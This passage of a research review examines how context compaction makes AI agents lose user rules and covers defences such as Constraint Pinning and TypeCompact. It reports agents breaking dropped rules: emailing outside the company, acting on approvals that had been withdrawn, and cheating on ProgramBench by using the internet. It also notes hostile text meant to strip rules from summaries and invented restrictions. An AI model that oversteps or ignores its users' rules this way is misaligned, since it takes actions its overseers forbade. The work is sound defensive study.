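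gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of the rules when it summarised its own research histories with the Anthropic prompt, so any trouble a summariser has with another model's history can't be the main cause of the loss here.

### What makes a rule more likely to survive

Summaries hardly grow with the length of the conversation, so longer conversations are compressed more. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 670 tokens for a 10,000-token agent history and about 860 for a 100,000-token one. That is one summary token for about every 15 tokens of the shorter history and every 117 of the longer one. Across the benchmark, compaction shortened 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average.

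A rule was also more likely to survive if the user gave it late. The table shows retention for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, in agent histories of two lengths.

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Retention rises steadily as the rule moves later in the history, whereas Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped curve for facts. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. Halving the history brings the first message much closer to that request and leaves the last message where it was, which matches the gains of 23, 13 and 1 percentage points.

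Rules stated late in a conversation probably have a greater advantage in practice than in these figures, because most harnesses keep the most recent part of the conversation word for word. Early rules are the ones at risk, and people tend to state how they want the work done at the start of a session.

Emphatic wording helped somewhat, but the summaries still lost most of the rules. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded rules in agent histories. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 19%, "This is an important constraint:" to 22%, and both together to 24%. With the Pi prompt, emphatic wording raised retention from 24% to between 36% and 38%.

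Repeating a rule also had a limited effect. Wang and colleagues restated a rule in randomly chosen user messages in the chat histories. Retention rose quickly over the first ten repetitions and levelled off after about 30. Few users would repeat a rule that often, even in a conversation of more than 250 messages.

The benchmark divides its rules into five types:

| Type | What the rule governs | Example |
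|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Wait for approval before sending anything |
| Information | What it may reveal or record | Don't write the user's phone number in any file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Reply only in bullet points |

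On average, the compactors kept process rules least often. Those based on language models tended to keep preferences most often, though the highest average for any type among the open-weight models was 36%. The order varied between sources. In the agent histories, for example, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 53% of information rules and 51% of preferences. In several comparisons, the compactors kept action rules, such as "ask before deleting anything", no more often than process rules. Wang and colleagues used only three rules of each type, so some of these differences may come from the particular rules they chose.

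### What agents do once the rule is gone

Retention tests show whether a summary keeps a rule, but an agent might still behave well without it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured behaviour directly. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then worked through routine requests before getting one that it could most naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. The agent had to respond with a tool call, and a program checked whether that call broke the rule, for example by including an outside address in the recipient field.

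Chen ran seven models through seven versions of the experiment, with 27 runs for each combination, or 1,323 runs in all. The main result comes from three of the versions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the context | After compaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
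| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | **47%** | **0%** | **30%** |

No model broke the rule in the 189 runs where it was in the context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. In a larger test with five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

DeepSeek broke rules more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than when it had never been given any (10 of 27). Chen concludes that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it, because the summary presents the forbidden task as normal pending work. However, the difference could be due to chance, and five of the seven models broke rules less often after compaction than without a rule.

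Another model judged 405 compacted contexts, some of which contained hostile text that encouraged omitting rules. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 contexts where it survived, but broke it 38% of the time in the 315 where it was gone. Three judges from different model families rated a smaller set, and by majority vote the figures were 0% and 40%. The 38% is close to the 37% in the inbox experiment, but the tasks and models were so different that the match may be a coincidence.

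The losses did the most damage to rules specific to one organisation. Five of the tasks had such rules, which forbid something normally harmless. The other four concerned general safety norms, which many models follow without being told to.

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
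| Send no status reports by email | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | 43 |
| Make changes only in one server region | 33 |
| Never delete production data | 14 |
| Never read private access keys | 10 |
| Never disclose social security numbers | 0 |
| Never turn off audit logs | 0 |

The average increase was 50 points for the organisation's own rules and 6 for the safety norms. A model that would refuse to disclose a social security number anyway behaves the same whether or not the summary mentions the rule, so the smaller increase doesn't show that summaries keep safety norms better. A test that used only such norms could therefore make compaction look harmless. Yue's order was like the organisation's rules, because deleting old newsletters is ordinary work for an email agent unless the user has forbidden it.

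How a rule reached the agent mattered as much as what it said. Chen gave three of the models the same five organisational rules in four ways. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not summarise. It raised them by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Memory files are safer than the 45-point rise suggests in products that put them in the system prompt or reload them after compaction. A memory note that the agent only looked up during the session is part of the conversation history and is as vulnerable to compaction as the rest of it.

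People with hostile intentions can also make such losses more likely if they control material that the agent reads.

### The causal argument

Chen's claim that compaction causes violations depends on four premises:

1. The agent follows the rule while the rule is in the context window.
2. Without the rule, the agent sometimes does what the rule forbids.
3. Compaction often removes the rule.
4. Nothing puts the rule back before the agent acts.

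If all four premises are true of an agent, compaction will cause it to violate instructions it would otherwise have followed. The evidence for each premise also shows where the argument doesn't apply.

The runs without violations support the first premise, but only for short histories. At 100,000 tokens, agents often break a rule that is still in their context. The second premise holds for the organisation's rules, which models often broke when they hadn't been given them, but it mostly fails for safety norms. Whether the third holds depends on the summariser. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept the rule in their summaries, which is probably why they hardly ever broke it after compaction. The fourth fails for rules in the system prompt and for those in a project's root CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code rereads from disk.

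In Chen's test of GLM-5.1, violations rose after compaction because the summary left out the rule. Gamage and others have found that long inputs weaken instructions even without compaction, so the model might have ignored the rule anyway. However, it never broke the rule when the rule was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into that same summary, violations returned to 0%. The two summaries were otherwise identical, so neither the length of the history nor any other effect of summarising can explain the difference.

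Chen also varied which model wrote the summary. The same model or another one then acted on it, with 15 runs for each pair on the five organisational rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Its good record evidently came from its own summaries rather than from a special tendency to obey. If the length of the original session were the cause, changing the author of the summary should have made little difference.

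Violations depend on the agent as well as the summariser, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summariser. When both agents worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%. Agents that have lost a rule can still differ in how cautious they are by default. Even so, a team that lets a cheaper model write the summaries can't assume that its main model will still behave well.

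Length does have its own effect in much longer histories. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b requests that tested six rules in four contexts. The model chose between two described actions in one version of the test and was free to write a reply or call a tool in the other.

| Context before the request | Compliance, two options | Compliance, free response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history without the rule | 43.3% | 27.8% |
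| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 97.0% | 99.7% |

In the free-response test, compliance was 26 points lower when the rule was somewhere in the full history than when it came right before the request. Compaction lowered compliance by another 42 points, to little better than if the user had never given the rule. When the agent had two options to choose from, the long history lowered compliance by 31 points and compaction by another 17. The relative size of the two losses therefore depends on how the experimenters measure compliance. The free-response test is closer to what an agent does at work, but its figures leave out replies that the judge found unclear.

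For some models, a rule in a long history had almost no effect even before compaction. In a similar test with all 15 rules, Qwen3-30B complied 44.5% of the time without the rule and 45.7% with the rule in the full history. After compaction, its compliance was 59.8%. The shorter context may have helped it use the few rules that survived.

### Approvals that outlive their withdrawal

A summary can also mislead an agent by keeping a permission but losing the message that cancelled it. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked summaries for statements about permissions that the record contradicted. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on invented office and coding tasks, each with a list of what the agent was allowed to do. At compaction, the model wrote a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continued from that summary.

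In one case, a manager named Ben Mehta approved renaming a file or record at the first step and withdrew the approval at the third. The summary mentioned the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but not the withdrawal. The fresh copy did the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the misleading sentence with neutral text, the copy did not do the renaming in any run.

False approvals were rare. Readers confirmed one in 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's, though the true rates may be higher because readers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged. Of 42 false approvals from the main tests, 18 followed a withdrawal that was in the model's context, and another 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve anything.

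When a false approval occurred, it made unauthorised actions more likely. Across two sets of tests, replacing the false sentences cut the number of runs with such an action from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu decided to combine those sets only after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. The models also invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and these can make an agent ask for approval it doesn't need.

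A user who changes a rule partway through a session runs a risk that one who states it once does not: the summary may keep the old rule and drop the new one. If a user first tells a photo agent to delete duplicates freely and later tells it to ask first, a summary with only the earlier message would be worse than one with neither, because the agent would still appear to have permission to delete without asking.

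### How closely the tests resemble real sessions

The chat histories in CONPACT are the least realistic part of the evidence. They join more than a hundred unrelated people's conversations, matched only by topic. A summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer applying, even though it begins with "For the rest of this session". Retention was lowest in these histories for most of the summarising models, and they make up a third of the 17% average.

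Artificial joins can't explain the losses elsewhere. The 100,000-token research histories are continuous sessions, and the open-weight models kept at most 19.6% of the rules in them. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 coding sessions in which the problem description already contained a rule, such as an instruction to ignore certain error messages. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

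Losing the rule mattered less in those coding sessions. After compaction, the model still chose the compliant option 80 to 86% of the time, compared with 93 to 98% when the experimenters restated the rule. The model had worked under the rule until then, so its earlier choices may have guided it. Some of the rules may also have matched what it would have done anyway.

A different weakness of Chen's experiments is that they forced the summaries to be very short. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A 15-word summary has hardly any room for a rule, and products are unlikely to use summaries that short.

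Summaries may be better compared by how much they shorten the history than by their word count. If Chen's histories were all about 5,900 tokens long, as in the test with GLM, a 300-word summary shortened them by a factor of roughly 14 and a 15-word summary by well over 200. The average factor of 182 in CONPACT is near the severe end of that range, and Wang and colleagues reached it with ordinary compaction prompts. Short summaries of long histories are therefore normal, though a summary of several hundred tokens can fit a one-line rule much more easily than a 15-word summary can.

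The violation rate also depended on the compaction method. Across the models, it was 38% when the harness kept only recent messages, 26% with an ordinary summary, and 0% when the harness kept the oldest turn along with the recent ones. Hermes protects the first exchange in a similar way.

Chen repeated the experiment with compaction components from software libraries for building agents. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. With a component from Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it every time. These components are in use, but the tasks were still Chen's own and ended with a request that invited a violation, so the figures don't measure how often such requests occur in ordinary work.

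Both papers also propose ways to keep rules out of the summary and restore them afterwards. Chen found that the damage grows when a harness compacts repeatedly. Neither paper gives a reliable loss rate for today's leading models in everyday use. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, note that Wang and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models with fairly small windows. Salle and colleagues found that, in recorded sessions with real users, summaries dropped rules about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

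## Losses over repeated summaries and in real working sessions

A long session can go through many compactions, and the model usually writes each new summary from the previous one. Suppose a father tells his photo agent to ask before deleting anything, and the first summary omits this rule. The second summary draws only on the first and the work done since, and neither contains the rule. As *Context Compaction Theory* points out, later compactions can only discard more of the original history, so a single compaction is the best case. The rule comes back only if something else supplies it, such as the father repeating it or the harness reloading a file that contains it.

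### How losses build up

If each summary kept a rule with the same probability *r*, regardless of what happened in earlier ones, the rule would survive *n* summaries with probability *r*ⁿ. At 90% per summary, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten. Real losses can be faster or slower than this.

Losses were faster in an experiment reported in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026). Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project constraints through an 88-turn conversation, stating each one once. One was never to use Redis for caching, and another set a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3. A model summarised the conversation three times, with more work between summaries. On average, 91% of the constraints survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. If each round had kept 91%, 75% would have survived all three. The first summary was easy because the whole conversation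 had only about 23,000 characters, or under 6,000 tokens, but the third had to cover much more work.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports a similar level of loss. Each round of summarizing shortened the context to about a sixth of its length, and after three rounds the model retained 36.8% of the tested information. It kept 62.0% of general knowledge but only 36.3% of corrections to procedures.

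Summaries can also introduce mistakes. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the final task will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary also distorts the next. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found many such mistakes but little sign that they accumulate. They used OpenClaw's compaction prompt on tasks in simulated apps and looked for plans and decisions that came from neither a tool's output nor the previous summary. The first summary in a run contained 4.3 of these on average, the second 3.9 and later ones 3.8, and most were new each time.

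These additions still did harm. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific line in a summary. In 15 of them, that line had restated the task with a different meaning. One user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary said only to send the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. The user's original request was still in the context, so keeping an instruction there does not fully protect it from a misleading summary.

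### The Compaction Cliff

The steepest reported loss comes from Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. They took 20 sets of instruction files from public code repositories and compacted them with Claude Code's `/compact` command and Sonnet 4.6. The prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round at 50%, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10% did, a drop they call the Compaction Cliff.

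How much of the fall comes from repetition depends on what "50% per round" means. If each round halved the previous output, the fifth would leave about 3% of the original text (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). The paper does not say whether the limit shrank this way. Some of its results suggest that it did, and others that it didn't.

Single compactions to different sizes suggest that the shrinking limit could explain most of the loss and that repetition itself added little. Sonnet kept 53% of the rules when it cut the text to half its size, 39% at a quarter and 24% at a tenth. Extending that trend to 3% of the text gives roughly 13%, close to the 10% kept after five rounds.

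The researchers' own method, which keeps rules unchanged, retained 96% of the rules after five rounds but only 80% after a single compaction to a tenth of the text. It could hardly have retained 96% if the five rounds had cut the text to 3% of its original length, so the limit for that method probably stayed near half the original length. If the same was true for Sonnet, repeated rewriting caused its fall to 10%.

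Other details make the exact percentages uncertain:

- The experimenters cut overlong outputs to the limit before scoring them, so a rule near the end could count as lost even though the model had kept it.
- The automatic scoring looked for key words. Human readers were stricter, often because a rule had lost a qualification.
- The paper's main results put survival after one round at 45% to 53% for four language models, but its limitations section gives 19% to 42%.
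- The repeated test covered only two of the four model families.

The test also compacted the instruction files. Rules in Claude Code's root CLAUDE.md, or in OpenClaw's AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, would not be lost this way, because those products supply the files again after each summary.

The experiment most closely resembles an agent that repeatedly condenses its own memory file, as agents in Hermes and Claude Code are told to do when the file gets too long. A rule lost during condensing is also gone from disk, so reloading the file can't restore it.

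### Compaction thresholds and task scores

An agent can lose its rules and still do its task well. Salle and colleagues measured both rule loss and task performance with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in OpenCode. The agents worked on three long benchmarks. In PaperBench, they reproduced published machine-learning research. In ProgramBench, they rebuilt a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. In PostTrainBench, they trained a small language model.

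The experimenters replaced OpenCode's usual compaction with their own version, in which the model summarised its entire history and then continued with only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to go on. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which greatly changed how often it happened. The table shows the average number per run.

| Threshold in tokens | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
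|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 1.0 |
| 200,000 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The compaction threshold did not measurably change the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. Gemini also has a window of that size, but it compacted too rarely for its results to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

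The number of compactions does not explain the difference between models. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, but GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries or recover from them more easily.

These results don't show the effect of waiting until a million-token window is nearly full, because the thresholds for models with windows that size were only 16% to 38% of the window. The scores also exclude runs that failed to produce a valid submission, and each benchmark included only a few tasks.

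None of the four alternative methods, including one that also saved the full history to disk, consistently beat ordinary summaries, and some did worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus's score did not clearly change.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, and the agent's work is in files it can reopen. An agent that forgets its progress can inspect its code, but the code may contain no sign that the user banned internet access.

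### Rule loss on ProgramBench

ProgramBench gives the agent three rules against cheating. It must not copy the original program, use the internet, or base its own version on the original. These rules appear only in the first user message, which the experimenters' compaction discards. Hermes protects the first exchange from compaction, so it would have kept all three rules.

Claude Sonnet 5 checked each summary for the three rules. A researcher who labelled 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's results mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the reported losses are probably slightly too low.

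The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules and kept 2.08, or 69%, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The table compares later summaries with the results expected from a constant survival rate of 69%.

| Summary in the run | Rules missing, out of three | Share kept | Prediction at a constant rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
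| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 2.6% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | under 0.01% |

Losses build up, but much more slowly than they would if every rule in every run had the same chance of surviving. Suppose instead that half the rules have a 95% chance of surviving each round and the other half have a 43% chance. The first summary still keeps 69% of the rules on average, but the tenth keeps 30% of the original set, because most of the rules lost early are the fragile ones and those that remain are lost more slowly.

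A rule may also become more durable once a summary includes it, since the model can copy the line into the next one. The unsupported plans that Min and Chen tracked followed a similar pattern: 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% three summaries later. If each summary had kept only 20.5% of the plans in the one before, 0.9% would have been left by then. These plans were not rules, so they support this only indirectly.

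The models differed greatly in how much they lost. The table covers all their ProgramBench summaries.

| Model | Average rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |

These differences affect the averages for later summaries. Even at the lowest threshold, Opus compacted only about five times per run, so most runs that reached a tenth summary probably used the GPT models. Both GPT models' first summaries already omitted more than one rule on average. The average number of missing rules therefore rises partly because Opus drops out of the sample, which makes each model's losses appear to grow faster than they do.

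The change in models probably doesn't account for the whole rise. If each model had lost its average number of rules from the start, Opus would have had to write at least two thirds of the first summaries to bring their average down to 0.92. The experimenters planned the same number of runs for each model, so a share that large is unlikely.

### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction could not have started it. Their appendix supports this only for Opus. For runs on two programs in which the agent broke a rule, the appendix shows when it first did so. Each total includes one unclear case.

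| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before any compaction | After a summary without the rule | After a summary with the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Opus typically cheated within about the first 30 steps of a roughly 1,400-step run, while the rules were still in its context. The GPT models usually cheated after a summary had dropped the rule they broke. That timing is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the cheating, because their summaries dropped most rules most of the time.

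A closer test used 60 runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction. For each rule and each summary, the researchers checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. It broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had dropped the rule and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations involved the internet ban.

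Chen found a much larger effect, but Chen's tasks ended with a request that invited the agent to break the missing rule. A ProgramBench agent may have no particular reason to use the internet between compactions, so losing the ban on it often makes no difference. The results are compatible with a real effect that appears only when the agent has a reason to break the rule.

Ordinary scores can fail to reflect rule violations. When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, results got worse as compactions accumulated. Runs with no compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more scored 0.28 below it. Without this adjustment, scores stayed within 0.07 of the average at every level of compaction. Runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave the agent more opportunities to cheat, so this comparison does not establish that compaction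 caused the decline.

### Losses in real coding sessions

Benchmarks normally give all their instructions at the start, whereas people add and change them as they work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns. The collection may not represent coding agents in general, because the developers had chosen to publish their session logs and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

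Salle and colleagues sampled 44 of these sessions that included a compaction. Across the sample, Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 constraints that users had explicitly stated and that still applied just before the compaction. The model then judged whether an agent could still identify each one from the next summary alone.

The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints. Losses depended heavily on what a constraint was about.

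| Type of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---:|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Leave a particular file alone | 36.8% |
| All constraints, including other types | | 19% |

A summary can describe the features being built in detail but omit that the user wanted a pause before the next phase. The rule "ask before deleting anything" is a process instruction, so the overall figure of 81% is too optimistic for it.

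With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. Feature requirements still survived best, but the order of the other two types in the table was reversed. Both judges used the same model-generated list of constraints. If that list left out less conspicuous constraints, which a summary is also likely to miss, the true loss would be higher.

When a dropped constraint became relevant again, the agent violated it in 7 of 24 cases (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for preserved constraints. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The gap was wider for process instructions, which agents violated in 4 of 7 cases when the instruction had been dropped and 3 of 19 when it had been preserved, but these numbers are very small. Another 24 dropped constraints never became relevant again, so losing them did no visible harm.

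### Why retention is 17% in one study and 81% in another

In the CONPACT benchmark, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long histories and found an average retention of 17% after a single compaction. The SWE-chat figure, also for a single compaction, is 81%, but it covers different rules and summarisers.

| Test | Rules kept |
|---|---:|
| CONPACT, average of all compactors | 17% |
| CONPACT, GPT-5.4 mini | 50% |
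| Rules already in coding tasks, open-weight language models | 21–29% |
| ProgramBench, first summary | 69% |
| SWE-chat, process instructions and scope exclusions | about 64% |
| SWE-chat, all constraints | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the types of rule. All 15 CONPACT rules concern how the agent behaves or presents its answers, and none specifies a feature to build. Feature requirements make up more than a third of the SWE-chat constraints and survive 94% of the time. For rules about conduct, a fairer comparison is 17% against about 64%.

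How many rules survive depends in large part on which model writes the summary. Weak summarisers pull the CONPACT average down, with GPT-5.4 mini averaging 50%. Strong models can also lose most of the rules. Across all its ProgramBench summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex kept only 9% of them, compared with 83% for Opus.

The surrounding text and the rule's relevance to the task also matter. CONPACT inserts a rule into a history produced without it, and most of its histories join separate sessions on similar topics. In SWE-chat, the rules came from the user directing the work, and the researchers counted only those that still applied to the current task or that the user had explicitly made general.

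Wang and colleagues collected 126 coding sessions in which the rule was already part of the task description. Qwen3-30B kept 22% of these rules, compared with an average of 2% of the inserted ones. Gemma 4 E4B kept 27%, compared with 6%, and gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 29%, compared with 19%. The agents sometimes restated the rule as they worked, which gave the summariser another chance to include it. Using natural rules and histories raised retention by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, far too little to reach 64%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the summarising models and their prompts, though no experiment has varied only those on the SWE-chat sessions.

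History length may also contribute. In CONPACT's agent sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, close to the 91% that Zahn and Chana found after one summary of a short conversation. At 100,000 tokens, with the rule in the first message, the best retention for an open-weight model in the main test was 36%.

If a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" is given only in the chat of a coding session, 64% is a more realistic starting estimate of its chance of surviving one compaction than either headline figure. If that rate stayed constant, the rule would have about a 26% chance of surviving three.

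## Keeping instructions out of the summary

The simplest way to protect a rule from compaction is to instruct the summarising model to keep it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt telling the model to include every user constraint that should govern later replies, along with its conditions. In the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Compliance rose by 11 and 15 percentage points, to 66% and 71% respectively. Even when Zerhoudi and colleagues instructed summarisers to keep every safety rule word for word, the best one lost nearly half of them.

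Making a rule more conspicuous helps little. Emphatic wording raised retention in agent sessions only from 9% to 24%, and the benefit of repetition soon levelled off. Restating the order after compaction reduced the number of sessions with inbox deletions from 30 in 100 to 13, but users can do this only if they notice the compaction.

Even with a better prompt, the summariser has to find one sentence in 100,000 tokens and identify it as important. Three stronger methods don't leave that decision to the summariser.

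### Constraint Pinning

Chen proposes a method called Constraint Pinning, which works in four steps:

1. The harness copies each rule into a separate store.
2. When the context fills up, the harness compacts the history but leaves the store alone.
3. It puts the stored rules back into the context word for word.
4. It checks that the new context still contains what each rule requires.

With pinning, the seven models Chen tested broke no rules in 189 runs, whereas after ordinary compaction they broke rules in 30% of runs. They also broke none in another 189 runs that included hostile text meant to get the rule dropped. Zero violations in 189 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

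Pinning could have made the agents too cautious, so Chen also gave three models permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in its original place in the full history.

A rule in the system prompt worked equally well, but only the operator can put one there. Marking incoming material as untrusted did not help, because a warning cannot restore a deleted rule. The violation rate was 43% with the warning and 40% with no defence.

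These results show what happens once the harness has the rule, but not how often a harness would find the rule in an ordinary conversation. The method also needs an explicit sentence stating the rule, so that it has something to copy.

### A separate list of the user's rules

Wang and colleagues automate the search for rules. Each time the user sends a message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks it for instructions that should outlast the current task. An instruction qualifies if it would still apply when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If that is unclear, the model leaves the instruction out.

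The model also receives the agent's previous message, so it can interpret a remark such as "do that going forward", and the existing list, so it can avoid duplicates. It writes each new rule as a single sentence with a short supporting quotation. After compaction, the harness adds the list to the end of the summary.

| Histories | Rules on the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
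|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent sessions | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The compliance figures come from questions with two possible answers, so about 54% is little better than guessing. Extraction is fast, taking no more than 13 seconds even for a chat history.

The extractor would probably catch fewer rules in practice. Every rule in this test began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it nearly obvious that the rule is a standing instruction. A user who types "ask before deleting anything" doesn't include such a phrase. The extractor also missed rules about actions most often, listing 88% of them overall and 83% of those in the chat histories.

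The extractor takes rules only from the user's messages, so a web page cannot directly add a false rule to the list, but the extractor also misses genuine rules in files that the agent opens.

### TypeCompact

TypeCompact, the method that Zerhoudi and colleagues propose, replaces the summariser's single judgement with a different treatment for each type of line.

| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
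| Constraint | Never prescribe a drug that the patient cannot take | Keep unchanged |
| Procedure | Run the tests before merging | Keep unchanged |
| Belief | The server uses an encrypted connection | Shorten |
| Preference | Indent with two spaces | Shorten |
| Past event | Rewrote the login module yesterday | Reduce to a placeholder |

A classifier labels each line, and the harness multiplies its confidence that a line is a constraint by a weight for the source. The weight is 1.5 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 0.75 for a tool result. Lines with an uncertain classification receive full protection. The harness then removes duplicates and measures the protected lines. If they do not fit, it reports that the result is unsafe. Otherwise, it shortens the other lines to fill the remaining space. Finally, a program checks that the core of every constraint is still there and restores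 any that are missing.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compressed instruction files to a half, a quarter and a tenth of their length. TypeCompact kept 100%, 95% and 80% of the constraints, while the best language-model summaries kept 53%, 39% and 24%. But at half length, TypeCompact lost about half the beliefs and preferences.

The 100% is largely due to the scoring method. The researchers counted only lines that the classifier had labelled as constraints, and TypeCompact copies exactly those lines, so a rule that the classifier missed did not count as lost. They also tested their own version of MaRS, an earlier design that ranks all lines on a single scale of usefulness. It kept 99% of the constraints at half length but only 75% and 43% at the smaller sizes, so protecting rules separately mattered more when the summary was shorter.

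They then tested how agents behaved with the compressed text. SafetyMed, their own benchmark, has 200 medical scenarios with official drug warnings; in each, the agent must either proceed or refuse. The retail and airline tasks come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers under a company policy.

| Text given to the agent | SafetyMed | Retail | Airline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full text | 96.5% | 28.6% | 34.2% |
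| Only the beginning | 98.0% | 29.2% | 15.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 summary | 92.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TypeCompact | 97.0% | 37.7% | 26.5% |

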